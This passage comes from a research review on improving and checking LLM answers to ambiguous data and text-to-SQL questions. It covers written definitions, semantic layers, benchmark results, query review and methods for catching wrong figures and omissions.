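Drafting a query first may help a model ask better questions. *Beyond Correctness* describes a "draft-then-ask" strategy in which the agent writes a complete query, guessing wherever the request is ambiguous, and then asks about the guesses it is least sure of, most important first. For the store question, a draft would need either one division or three, which makes the choice of average hard to overlook.

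A model that gives several labelled answers spares the user from answering clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata trained a small Qwen model to do this by rewarding it for covering every valid reading of an ambiguous question and penalising extra answers to a clear one. They tested it on AMBROSIA, a set of database questions in which the ambiguous ones have 2.3 valid answers on average.

| Method | All readings found, AMBROSIA | All readings found, AmbiQT |
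|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen model with instructions only | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Small model, trained to copy examples | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| Small model, trained with rewards | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The trained models had seen similar questions from AMBROSIA but none from AmbiQT. The model that learned by copying examples did much worse on AmbiQT, which suggests it had mostly learned the patterns of one dataset. The reward-trained model declined less but still missed at least one reading in half the AmbiQT questions. It also gave too many answers, and about a quarter of its answers to AMBROSIA's clear questions were wrong or unnecessary.

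Xu and colleagues covered more of the possible readings without training a model. Their method decides whether a request is ambiguous, then answers each reading in a separate call to the model. The share of ambiguous requests for which it returned every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer, and precision on clear requests didn't fall. In simulated conversations, it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question did. That count doesn't include the time a person spends reading and comparing the answers.

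Giving an answer for each interpretation is easy to follow when there are two, but not when there are many. Saparina and Lapata set a limit of five and suggest that asking the user to clarify may work better beyond that. The store question already has six interpretations, and choices about tax or dates would multiply them. A model could combine the methods by giving the most likely answer, stating its definition, and adding only the alternative that differs most: "15.0%, which is total profit divided by total revenue for all three stores, including West. The simple average of the three stores' margins is 21.7%." A manager who hadn't known there was a choice could then pick a definition and save it for next quarter.

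## How much do written definitions improve accuracy?

In April, Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked three models the same questions about a retail database, with and without a document of definitions. The document raised the share of correct answers from about half to about two-thirds (*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, 2026). Both work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers.

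### A retail database with and without a document

The database is a Microsoft sample for a fictional retailer, with 25 tables and sales from 2007 to 2009. The 100 questions range from simple counts to requests with ambiguous business terms. For each question, the model received the schema, which lists every table and column. In one of the two conditions, it also received an 8,969-character document written by an analyst who knew the data. The document contains formulas for measures such as gross margin and return rate, rules for choosing between similar tables, and notes on how the database stores its values.

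The model then wrote a single SQL query, with no chance to test it or correct mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the result matched that of a reference query. One reference query needed too much memory to run, which left 99 questions.

| Model | Schema only | With the document | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
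| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

Each model answered the same questions under both conditions, so the researchers could use McNemar's test, which considers only the answers that changed between right and wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7, 22 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. If the document made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. The evidence for the other two models is stronger.

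Many of the errors that disappeared involved stock levels. The database records each store's stock every day. If a store has 40 umbrellas on Monday, 38 on Tuesday and 35 on Wednesday, it has 35 in stock, but a query that adds up the column returns 113. Without the document, models often made this mistake and got totals about 1,000 times too large, roughly what three years of daily records would produce. The document's rule to use only the latest record for each product and store corrected the answers to nearly all of these questions.

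Dates caused another group of errors. The data ends on 31 December 2009, but models without the document counted "last quarter" back from today's date and found no data. "Sales" was also ambiguous without the document, because it could mean online sales or sales through all channels, which are in different tables. The document specifies online sales.

Adding up daily stock records is an execution error, because the meaning of "stock" was clear. Choosing the wrong kind of sales is an interpretation error. The document reduced both, but Rumiantsau and Fokeev don't report how many of each it removed.

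Almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Many were to questions that involved percentiles, correlations or rankings with a threshold, which the document didn't define. Other questions needed long, complicated queries, and a few were ambiguous.

Several features of the test may have made the document look more useful than it would be elsewhere. The analyst had not seen the final questions, but earlier drafts of them may have influenced the document. However, Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the project's code repository, describes the document as a single version that nobody tuned to raise the scores. The judge was also one of the models under test, but it received the same score as GPT-5.4 with the document, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

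The limit of one attempt probably matters more. An agent that can look at the data might discover that the records end in 2009, or notice that a store can't have a million umbrellas. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention, without giving details, a separate experiment in which an agent had equivalent knowledge but did no better than the models with only the schema.

The paper also concludes that having the document matters more than the choice of model. That seems right for these three models, but the paper acknowledges that 99 questions are too few to reliably detect differences of about five points. More capable models have since come out, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

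### Gains from 8 to 70 points

Other tests found very different gains. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, introduced the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD and ran it with and without a written hint for each question. Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*, gave GPT-4 a document about a drug company's safety database. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared SQL written by a model with SQL compiled from stored definitions.

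| Test | Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | GPT-4 | Added a hint to each question | 34.9% | 54.9% |
| Drug-safety database | GPT-4 | Added a document about the database | 8.3% | 78.3% |
| Insurance database | GPT-5.3-Codex | Replaced the model's SQL with compiled SQL | 84.1% | 100% |
| Insurance database | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Replaced the model's SQL with compiled SQL | 90.0% | 98.2% |

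These gains are hard to compare because the models started with very different amounts of information. The drug-safety database has more than 500 tables, and its schema fills 290 pages. For each question, software retrieved the seven most relevant passages, each up to 1,000 characters. GPT-4 therefore saw at most a few pages of the schema and may not have seen the table it needed. The document described 33 essential tables in plain language and included a glossary and business rules, so it also helped the model find the right part of the database.

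Painter and colleagues tried to separate these effects by cutting the schema to the 33 tables that the reference queries needed, without adding the document. The share of the 60 queries that were fully correct rose only slightly, to 10%, but the share that needed just one or two small edits rose from 13% to 40%. If queries needing small edits also count as successes, the score was 22% with the full schema, 50% with the short one and 92% with the document. On this looser measure, about two-fifths of the 70-point gain could have come from a shorter schema alone.

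Another difference is how closely the added text fits the test questions. BIRD's annotators recorded the hints when they wrote the reference queries, so a hint often contains the missing fact. For example, one hint explains that "C" in a basketball database's position column means "center". About 70% of the questions need stored values explained in this way, while 24% need knowledge of the subject, such as the meaning of a financial indicator. Human experts improved as much as GPT-4 did, from 72.4% to 93.0%, so the questions lacked information that even skilled people couldn't infer. The percentages are approximate because many of BIRD's reference answers are wrong.

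Kim and colleagues warn that descriptions in a semantic layer can drift towards encoding the expected answers to known test questions. Their agent got 515 of 547 tasks (94.2%) right on the Snowflake part of Spider 2.0. They didn't run the same agent without its semantic layer, so it is unknown how much the layer contributed to that score.

The insurance test left less room for improvement, because a model that starts at 84.1% can gain at most 15.9 points. Ganz and Perigaud of dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, asked 11 questions 20 times each. With the semantic layer, the model chose measures and groupings, and software wrote the SQL. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the 11 questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express. Both models therefore scored 72.7% (8 out of 11) with it at first, compared with 64.5% when they wrote their own SQL.

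Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model combine existing tables into three new ones, meant to make all 11 questions answerable. When the models wrote their own SQL, the new tables raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 19.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 25.5. Switching to the semantic layer after that added 15.9 and 8.2 points, so the better-organised tables helped more than the compiled definitions did.

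A later test suggests that joins were the main difficulty. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a system from the software company Bodo answered correctly in all 220 runs without the three extra tables. Software profiled the columns, a language model described them, and a compiler wrote the joins. Bodo used a different model and had to replace part of the original test software, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if a system can get a perfect score without handwritten definitions, the test is a poor measure of how much definitions help.

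Compiled SQL changes how a system fails. When dbt's layer couldn't express a question, it returned an error message, while the models' own SQL tended to return a plausible wrong number. But the model still has to choose the measure, and if it chooses the wrong one, the software will accurately calculate a quantity the user didn't ask for.

### Definitions as text and as rules that code checks

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested whether it helps to check a query against the definitions before running it. The main test has 100 questions about an invented group of car dealers. For 82 of them the model should write SQL, and for the other 18 it should ask for clarification or decline. Claude Opus 4.8 answered them with four kinds of support:

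- **Schema only:** the list of tables and columns.
- **Retrieved descriptions:** descriptions of the tables and columns that seemed relevant.
- **Definitions as text:** approved definitions of measures and dimensions.
- **GROUND:** the same definitions, approved joins, conventions for dates and ambiguous terms, and a rule specifying which dealers the user may see. A program checks each query and lists any violations, and the model has up to three chances to revise it or decline.

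One check tests whether the model counts by order rather than by order line. When given only the schema, the model answered a question about the number of repair orders by counting rows in a table that has one row per order line. The approved formula counts each order number once, and the program rejects a plain row count.

| Support | Wrong metric | Wrong grain | Missing filter | Broke the access rule | Correct results |
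|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 1% | 15% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Retrieved descriptions | 1% | 15% | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| Definitions as text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 50.0% |
| GROUND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.1% |

The model scored 0% when given only the schema, but it had no way of knowing how this company defines "service revenue". The definition includes only closed orders, retail customers, posted lines and active dealers. The schema contains the columns for these filters but not the rule that combines them.

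Text alone removed the errors in metrics, grain and filters, so the checks can't have reduced them further. The checks probably explain only a small part of the 45-point difference between the last two rows. They led to revisions on nine of the 82 SQL questions, which would account for only 11 points even if every revision corrected a wrong answer. Only GROUND received the access rule and the date conventions, so the text-only version often broke them.

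The zeros in the last row are also less surprising because the program that checks GROUND's queries uses the same rules as the program that scores them. To address this, Pillai ran a second test on real records of car-safety complaints, with 40 questions and reference queries written by hand. Results were correct 65% of the time with only the schema, 68% with definitions as text and 100% with GROUND. The text-only version again broke the access rule on a third of the questions, which may explain most of its wrong answers.

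GROUND used an average of 10,714 tokens per question, five times as many as the schema-only version, and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. The version with definitions as text used 6,102 tokens. Most of the extra cost comes from the long prompt, which changes little between questions, so a provider that stores and reuses the processed prompt could charge less for it. In Cube's test, the document increased the input by only 14% to 22%, because the schema was already long.

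Pillai then wrote 40 harder questions about the car-safety data. Sixteen of them asked for plausible measures that the definitions didn't contain, such as an injury rate or a "complaint severity index". GROUND was supposed to decline these. With Claude Opus 4.8, it used an unapproved metric on 7.5% of the questions, compared with 55% for the versions without approved definitions. In all three runs, it invented a formula for year-over-year change. Many users would welcome that formula, but it broke the rule. The program didn't stop it, and relied on the model to recognise when a measure had no definition.

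Passing the checks also doesn't make a query correct. With GROUND, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B never left out a required filter or broke the access rule on the harder questions, yet only 25% of its results were correct. That was lower than its 32% average without definitions or checks, possibly because the long prompt made it harder for the model to write working SQL.

### Definitions, storage facts and code

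All these tests add more than definitions. The added material falls into three groups:

| What was added | Example |
|---|---|
| A definition | In the drug-safety database, a "new case" can be one without an assigned user or one that the assigned user hasn't accepted yet. |
| A fact about storage | The same database has no table of follow-up letters. They are attachments whose classification contains "FU Attempt". |
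| Enforcement by code | GROUND rejects a query that counts order lines as orders. |

The difference between a definition and a storage fact matters because an agent can sometimes discover storage facts by itself. In an early version of Pillai's test, GROUND searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that contained "2025-Q4" and found nothing. It could have found the right format by looking at the column, but it could not have found out from the data that the retailer's managers mean online sales when they say "sales".

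BIRD's hints and the documents by Cube and by Painter and colleagues combine definitions with facts about how the data is stored. The dbt test also adds compiled code, and GROUND adds checks and an access rule. Therefore, none of their headline gains can be credited to better definitions alone.

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, separates some of these effects using DABstep, the benchmark of questions about card payments and fees. Ye wrote a "data contract", a file with definitions, facts about storage and rules about what the agent may do, and gave the agent special tools to look up individual entries. For comparison, Ye emptied every description and formula in the file but kept the names, tools and instructions. An agent that looked up the fees in this version learned only that no documentation was available. In two other setups, the agent had ordinary database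 tools, one with only the schema and one with the benchmark's whole manual in the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of hard tasks that each model got right.

| Model | Schema only | Empty contract | Manual in the prompt | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.9 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6 | 22.6 | 42.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 68.4 |
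| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 77.4 |

The full contract differs from the empty one only in its written content, which raised accuracy by 26 to 36 points. This is better evidence for the value of written explanations than Cube's test, because the agents here could run queries and correct them. The gain was limited to fees, the subject of the contract. Fees account for 294 of the 332 hard tasks, and on the other 38 the full contract was no clear improvement over the manual.

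The gap between the last two columns is large even though the manual contains most of the same rules. One rule is that a blank in the fee table means "applies to every value", so a query for the average fee for a certain credit transaction must include the fees with a blank in the credit column. The agent with the contract looked up the rule and got the correct 0.352294. The agent with the manual left those fees out and got 0.353053, which is off by only 0.2%.

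Ye suggests that agents overlook a rule in the middle of a long prompt but use one they have just looked up. On 97 tasks that required six such rules, GPT-5.6 Sol included all six in its SQL 98% of the time with the contract and 4% with the manual. Looking things up apparently didn't help Cube's agent, but Cube's document was less than half as long as this manual, so it may have been easier to use directly from the prompt.

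Ye also compiled the contract's formulas into database views, which gave the reference answer on all 176 tasks they covered. When the models wrote their own SQL from the contract, they got 60.8% to 94.9% of these tasks right, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. Compiling the formulas could therefore prevent many mistakes by weaker models but only a few by the strongest one. The perfect score is an upper limit, because Ye matched the questions to the views with fixed patterns, while a real agent would have to choose the right view itself. The views also covered only 53% of the hard tasks.

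The individual results are less stable than the averages. When Ye repeated one run at temperature zero with nearly identical software, 94 of 401 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes almost balanced out, with 52 in one direction and 42 in the other. Some of the answers that got worse with Cube's document may therefore have changed by chance. DABstep keeps its reference answers secret, so Ye reconstructed most of them from published results. The official graders checked two of the GLM-5.3-Flash runs and confirmed a large gap. Accuracy was 51.9% with the contract and 18.8% with the manual.

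### The precision of a definition

None of these tests varies only how precise a definition is, though Ye came close. The manual defines some ranges as "between A and B", which leaves unclear where a value exactly on the boundary belongs. The contract specifies this, and also explains that some columns use an empty list instead of a blank to mean "every value", which the manual doesn't mention. Reversing just the rule about empty lists in the compiled version changed the answers to 87 of 97 tasks.

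But that experiment replaced a correct rule with a wrong one. Leaving the rule out might do less harm, because an agent could notice the empty lists in the data and work out what they mean. Ye proposes testing a contract without its seven clarifying sentences but hasn't run that test.

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Xu and colleagues. When models had missed one interpretation of a request, they usually calculated the result for it once the request specified that interpretation. This suggests that precise wording can prevent many interpretation errors. However, the wording was in the request itself, so the models did not have to find it in a long document.

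A direct test of written definitions would change only the definition, for example from "average profit margin" to "total profit divided by total revenue for all stores", and keep the schema, the storage facts and the tools the same. It would also need data on which the possible readings give different numbers, because otherwise a query that uses the wrong reading can pass. In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed what definitions required, such as whether a refund counts in the month of the refund or the month of the original sale, and checked existing queries against the changed definitions. Those two refund rules give the same monthly totals if nobody has returned anything yet. Of 144 cases in which a query didn't follow the definition, 63 still gave the right number on the current data.

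## How can a wrong number be caught?

Recomputing a number catches faulty arithmetic, but it repeats the model's choice of average. Suppose the bank wants the pooled margin of all three stores, which is 15.0%, and the model reports 21.7%. When the manager asks it to check its work, the model averages 20%, 10% and 35% again, this time in Python, and gets the same result because the arithmetic was right the first time. If the model had instead divided 67,500 by 450,000 and reported 16.0%, recomputing would have caught the error.

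### Six checks on one margin

The manager can catch a wrong average by checking it against a known total. The pooled margin multiplied by total revenue must equal total profit. The unrounded mean margin gives 97,500, but the stores made only 67,500. The pooled margin without West also fails, because 12.5% of 450,000 is 56,250. However, the mean margin of North and South passes, because it also happens to be 15.0%. The manager can catch that reading by running the calculation on the test table with East, Hill, Lake and Port, where the reading gives 13.3% instead of 18.3%.

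| Check | An error it would catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the result in code | 67,500 / 450,000 comes out as 16.0% | The model correctly averages the margins, but the bank wants the pooled margin |
| Reconcile with a known total | Revenue comes to 400,000 because West is missing | One revenue figure is 10,000 too high and another 10,000 too low |
| Test on a small table with a known answer | The program uses any of the five other readings | The program misreads a cell in the real file |
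| Read the formula or query | It averages margins instead of dividing one total by the other | The formula is right, but the file is last year's |
| Count included and excluded rows | The calculation used two stores instead of three | It used the right stores and the wrong kind of average |
| Trace each input to its source | South's profit came from the wrong column | The calculation never used one of the stores |

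Recomputing, reconciling and counting take seconds in code, but checking against a known answer takes more work. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) point out in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* that test cases usually don't exist, because people tend to build spreadsheets for problems that nobody has modelled before. Shortcuts such as setting every input to 1 reveal some errors, but with the store table, all six readings would give the same answer, 100%.

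Recomputing probably matters least for the strongest models. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examined why agents got the final figures wrong when they built financial spreadsheets. For Claude and GPT agents, 85% of faulty attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgment, and 13% came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. One of the building errors was a loan with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46, which counting the payments would have caught.

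### Checking against a separate source

If the bookkeeper types South's profit as 13,000 instead of 30,000, the pooled margin comes out as 11.2%. Recomputing it from the same file, even with a second model, will give 11.2% again. Only a comparison with an outside source, such as the company's accounts, can expose the mistake.

Rajpurohit and colleagues, whose prototype had presented AMD's figures as NVIDIA's, studied this problem in a controlled experiment in November 2026. They took questions about company filings, each with a passage containing the answer, and made a second version of each passage, changing only the key figure. They multiplied it by 1.18, 1.27, 0.82 or 0.73, so revenue of 500 million might become 590 million. Each model answered every question five times with each version.

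The researchers then compared two checks. The first accepted an answer if its figure appeared in the altered passage, which the model had read, and the second accepted it only if the figure appeared in the original passage.

| | Mistral-7B (60 questions) | DeepSeek-R1-8B (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five answers, original passage | 55% | 26% |
| Agreement among the five answers, altered passage | 59% | 20% |
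| Majority answer correct, original passage | 50% | 35% |
| Majority answer correct, altered passage | 0% | 3% |
| Answers flagged by the check against the altered passage | 35% | 68% |
| Answers flagged by the check against the original passage | 77% | 90% |

Mistral's answers agreed with each other about as often when all were wrong as when half were right. The agreement was never high, but a user who relied on it would have had no warning. The first check missed most of the errors because the false figure was in the passage. The second check caught every answer the first did, plus 25 more from Mistral.

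The 77% is an upper limit, because the researchers already had the correct passage, which a real system would have to find. Even so, the check missed 14 of Mistral's 60 wrong answers. Those answers must have contained some other number from the original passage, perhaps the figure for another year. Finding a number in the source therefore doesn't show that it is the right number.

The general rule is that the chance of an undetected error is the chance of an error multiplied by the chance that the check misses it:

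*P*(undetected error) = *P*(error) × *P*(missed | error)

If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a check misses a fifth of those, 1% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the check uses the same faulty copy of the data as the model, it may miss nearly all the errors that the copy causes, and the share of undetected wrong answers may stay close to 5%.

### Using a model to review queries

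Many managers lack the skill to read a formula or query, so they may want a model to read it for them. Databases already reject queries with broken syntax or unknown columns, and models are good at correcting those queries. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), a self-correction step with Claude Opus 4.6 fixed every such error except timeouts and one undefined column. It didn't fix semantic errors, in which a query runs but doesn't do what the user asked.

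Most failures are of that second kind. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that 658 of 667 wrong queries by an older text-to-SQL system on BIRD were semantic errors. Its test asked six models whether each of 2,018 queries, 999 of them wrong, matched its question. The models averaged 75.2% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The table shows three of the six models.

| Model | Wrong queries flagged | Correct queries accepted | Overall accuracy |
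|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 68.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.3% | 86.2% | 76.8% |

Half the queries in this test were wrong. In a system where only 100 of 1,000 are wrong, GPT-4o would flag 85 of those and about 280 correct ones. A person would have to read about 370 queries, and 15 wrong ones would still get through. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the researchers counted a query as correct if it returned the right result on the current data, which a faulty query can do by luck.

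Liu and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of error. The best model named the error in 71% of cases where the query left out a condition stated in the question. But no model got above 14% when the condition was only implied, or above 7% when the query mishandled duplicates. None ever identified the wrong type of join. For example, if a question asks for all students and their grades, including students who haven't taken any courses, the wrong join leaves those students out. Several of the errors that were hardest to name therefore affect which rows the query counts. A model can still flag a query without naming the reason, so these percentages don't measure how many such errors go unnoticed.

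The researchers also found 106 faulty reference queries in BIRD's development set with GPT-4o's help, and confirmed them by hand. Two of the audits described earlier corrected 259 and 412 questions in the same set, so GPT-4o probably missed many, though the audits used different criteria.

Fixed rules can catch some wrong numbers. *PV-SQL* (2026) describes software that derives requirements from the wording of a question. For example, if a question asks for the "top five", the query must sort its results and return only the first five. Like the checks in GROUND, such rules catch only the violations that someone has defined.

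The six models Liu and colleagues tested are old now, and newer ones would probably do better. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, where models had to repair large workbooks, different models were good at different errors. GPT-5.2 repaired 57% of the cells affected by double counting but only 20% of those affected by a wrong sign. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 40% and 87%. A second model may therefore find errors that the first would miss again, although the benchmark didn't test models in pairs.

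Errors can also be missed in small spreadsheets. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit calculation with 12 planted errors, and each model found between 2 and 12 of them. A harder set of formulas, for classifying triangles, had four errors. No model found either of the two that made a formula return the wrong variable.

### Signals from inside a model

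A model's internal vectors may contain signs of an error that its text doesn't show. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, July 2026) tested this on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark on company filings, by writing out their steps without running code. Wang then repeated every question a model had got wrong, and a sample of the others, eight times each. When all eight repeats matched the original answer, that answer was still wrong an estimated 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

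Wang trained a probe on each model's vectors to separate right answers from wrong ones. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the unanimous answers on FinQA and a second benchmark, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77. The best signals from the models' output, such as token probabilities or the model's own assessment of its answer, scored 0.55 to 0.63.

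The advantage over guessing is smaller than it looks. In a pilot, a probe on a model with random weights reached about 0.63, because some answers can be predicted from surface features of the text. Wang also estimates that the marking program mislabels 4% to 6% of the answers.

Such a probe could still help a company decide which answers a person should review. Qwen3-8B got about 30% of the FinQA questions wrong. Reviewing the most suspicious fifth of its answers would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewers would find 135 errors in the 200 answers they read. The other 165 errors would remain in the 800 unread answers, or about one in five.

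The probe beat the output signals by the most on errors in computation and sign, and by less when the model had picked the wrong item or period from the filing. A probe trained on one benchmark did much worse on the other, usually worse than the output signals did there. A company would therefore need to train a probe for its own kind of question, which requires access to the model's internal vectors. Commercial services generally don't give that access. Wang didn't test larger models or models trained to reason at length.

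### How many errors people make and find

People also make mistakes in spreadsheets, and researchers have measured them for decades. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group holds yearly meetings on the subject. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, summarises the main results:

| Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with an error when people build a spreadsheet alone | 3.9% | 14 laboratory studies with 967 people |
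| Spreadsheets in use with at least one error | 94% | 85 intensive inspections |
| Errors that people find when they inspect a spreadsheet | 60% | 9 experiments with over 1,000 people |

If the error rate is 3.9% per cell and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 formulas behind a result are right is 0.961¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. Real errors are less independent. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each error affected about ten cells on average.

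The 60% is an average, and some errors are much harder to find than others. In one experiment with experienced developers, fewer than 10% of participants found each of the three hardest errors, and nobody found all 14. Panko reports that people are especially bad at noticing omissions. In another experiment, more spreadsheet experience made inspectors faster but didn't help them find more errors.

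Adding inspectors helps less than it would if their misses were independent. In that case, three people who each find 60% of errors would together find 94% (1 − 0.4³). *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) puts the share found by group inspection, in which several people check every cell, at only about 80%. The likely reason is that inspectors tend to miss the same hard errors.

In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors that others had made naturally, while two auditing programs that flag suspicious cells found almost none. Both the people and the programs were better at finding mistakes in carrying out a plan than flaws in the plan itself.

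These figures show that people also make errors in spreadsheets, and that one person checking a model's work is likely to miss some of its errors. They don't show whether people or models make more errors. The human error rate of 3.9% comes from laboratory tasks that differed from the SpreadsheetBench 2 modelling tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6 got 10% of cells wrong. The human 60% is the share of errors found, while the model's rate of about 50% in the debugging tasks is the share of cells repaired. To compare them, someone would have to give people and models the same workbooks and the same amount of time, and mark their work in the same way.

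### Checking for missing rows

Omissions also take the most work to find. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 leases and a model lists six that need attention but misses three, as one agent did in the test by Garre and colleagues. The landlord can check the six by reading them, but would have to read the other 994 to make sure the model missed none. A random sample would help little, because reading 60 of the 994 would turn up at least one of the missed leases only 17% of the time. For a 95% chance, the landlord would have to read about 630.

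Grossman and colleagues suggest that a model's draft is worth having if writing the prompt, checking the result and correcting it take less time than doing the work from scratch. The 85 inspections in Panko's table took several days per spreadsheet, which would use up most time savings. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that agents completed audit tasks considerably faster than auditors, but that professionals still had to review the results. It concludes that such an agent's value also depends on how easily auditors can review its output.

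The model can make omissions easier to check by accounting for every row. Its program can label all 1,000 leases as included or excluded and give a reason for each exclusion, instead of listing only the six it included. The landlord can then check a few reasons instead of 994 leases. If the only reason is "no rent discount about to end", the landlord can see that the program never looked at break clauses, which is how the agent in GDP.xlsx missed its three leases.

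The counts must also add up to the number of leases the landlord really has. A program that never opened one of the files could still account for every row it read, so the total of 1,000 has to come from a source other than the files, such as the list of tenants who pay rent.
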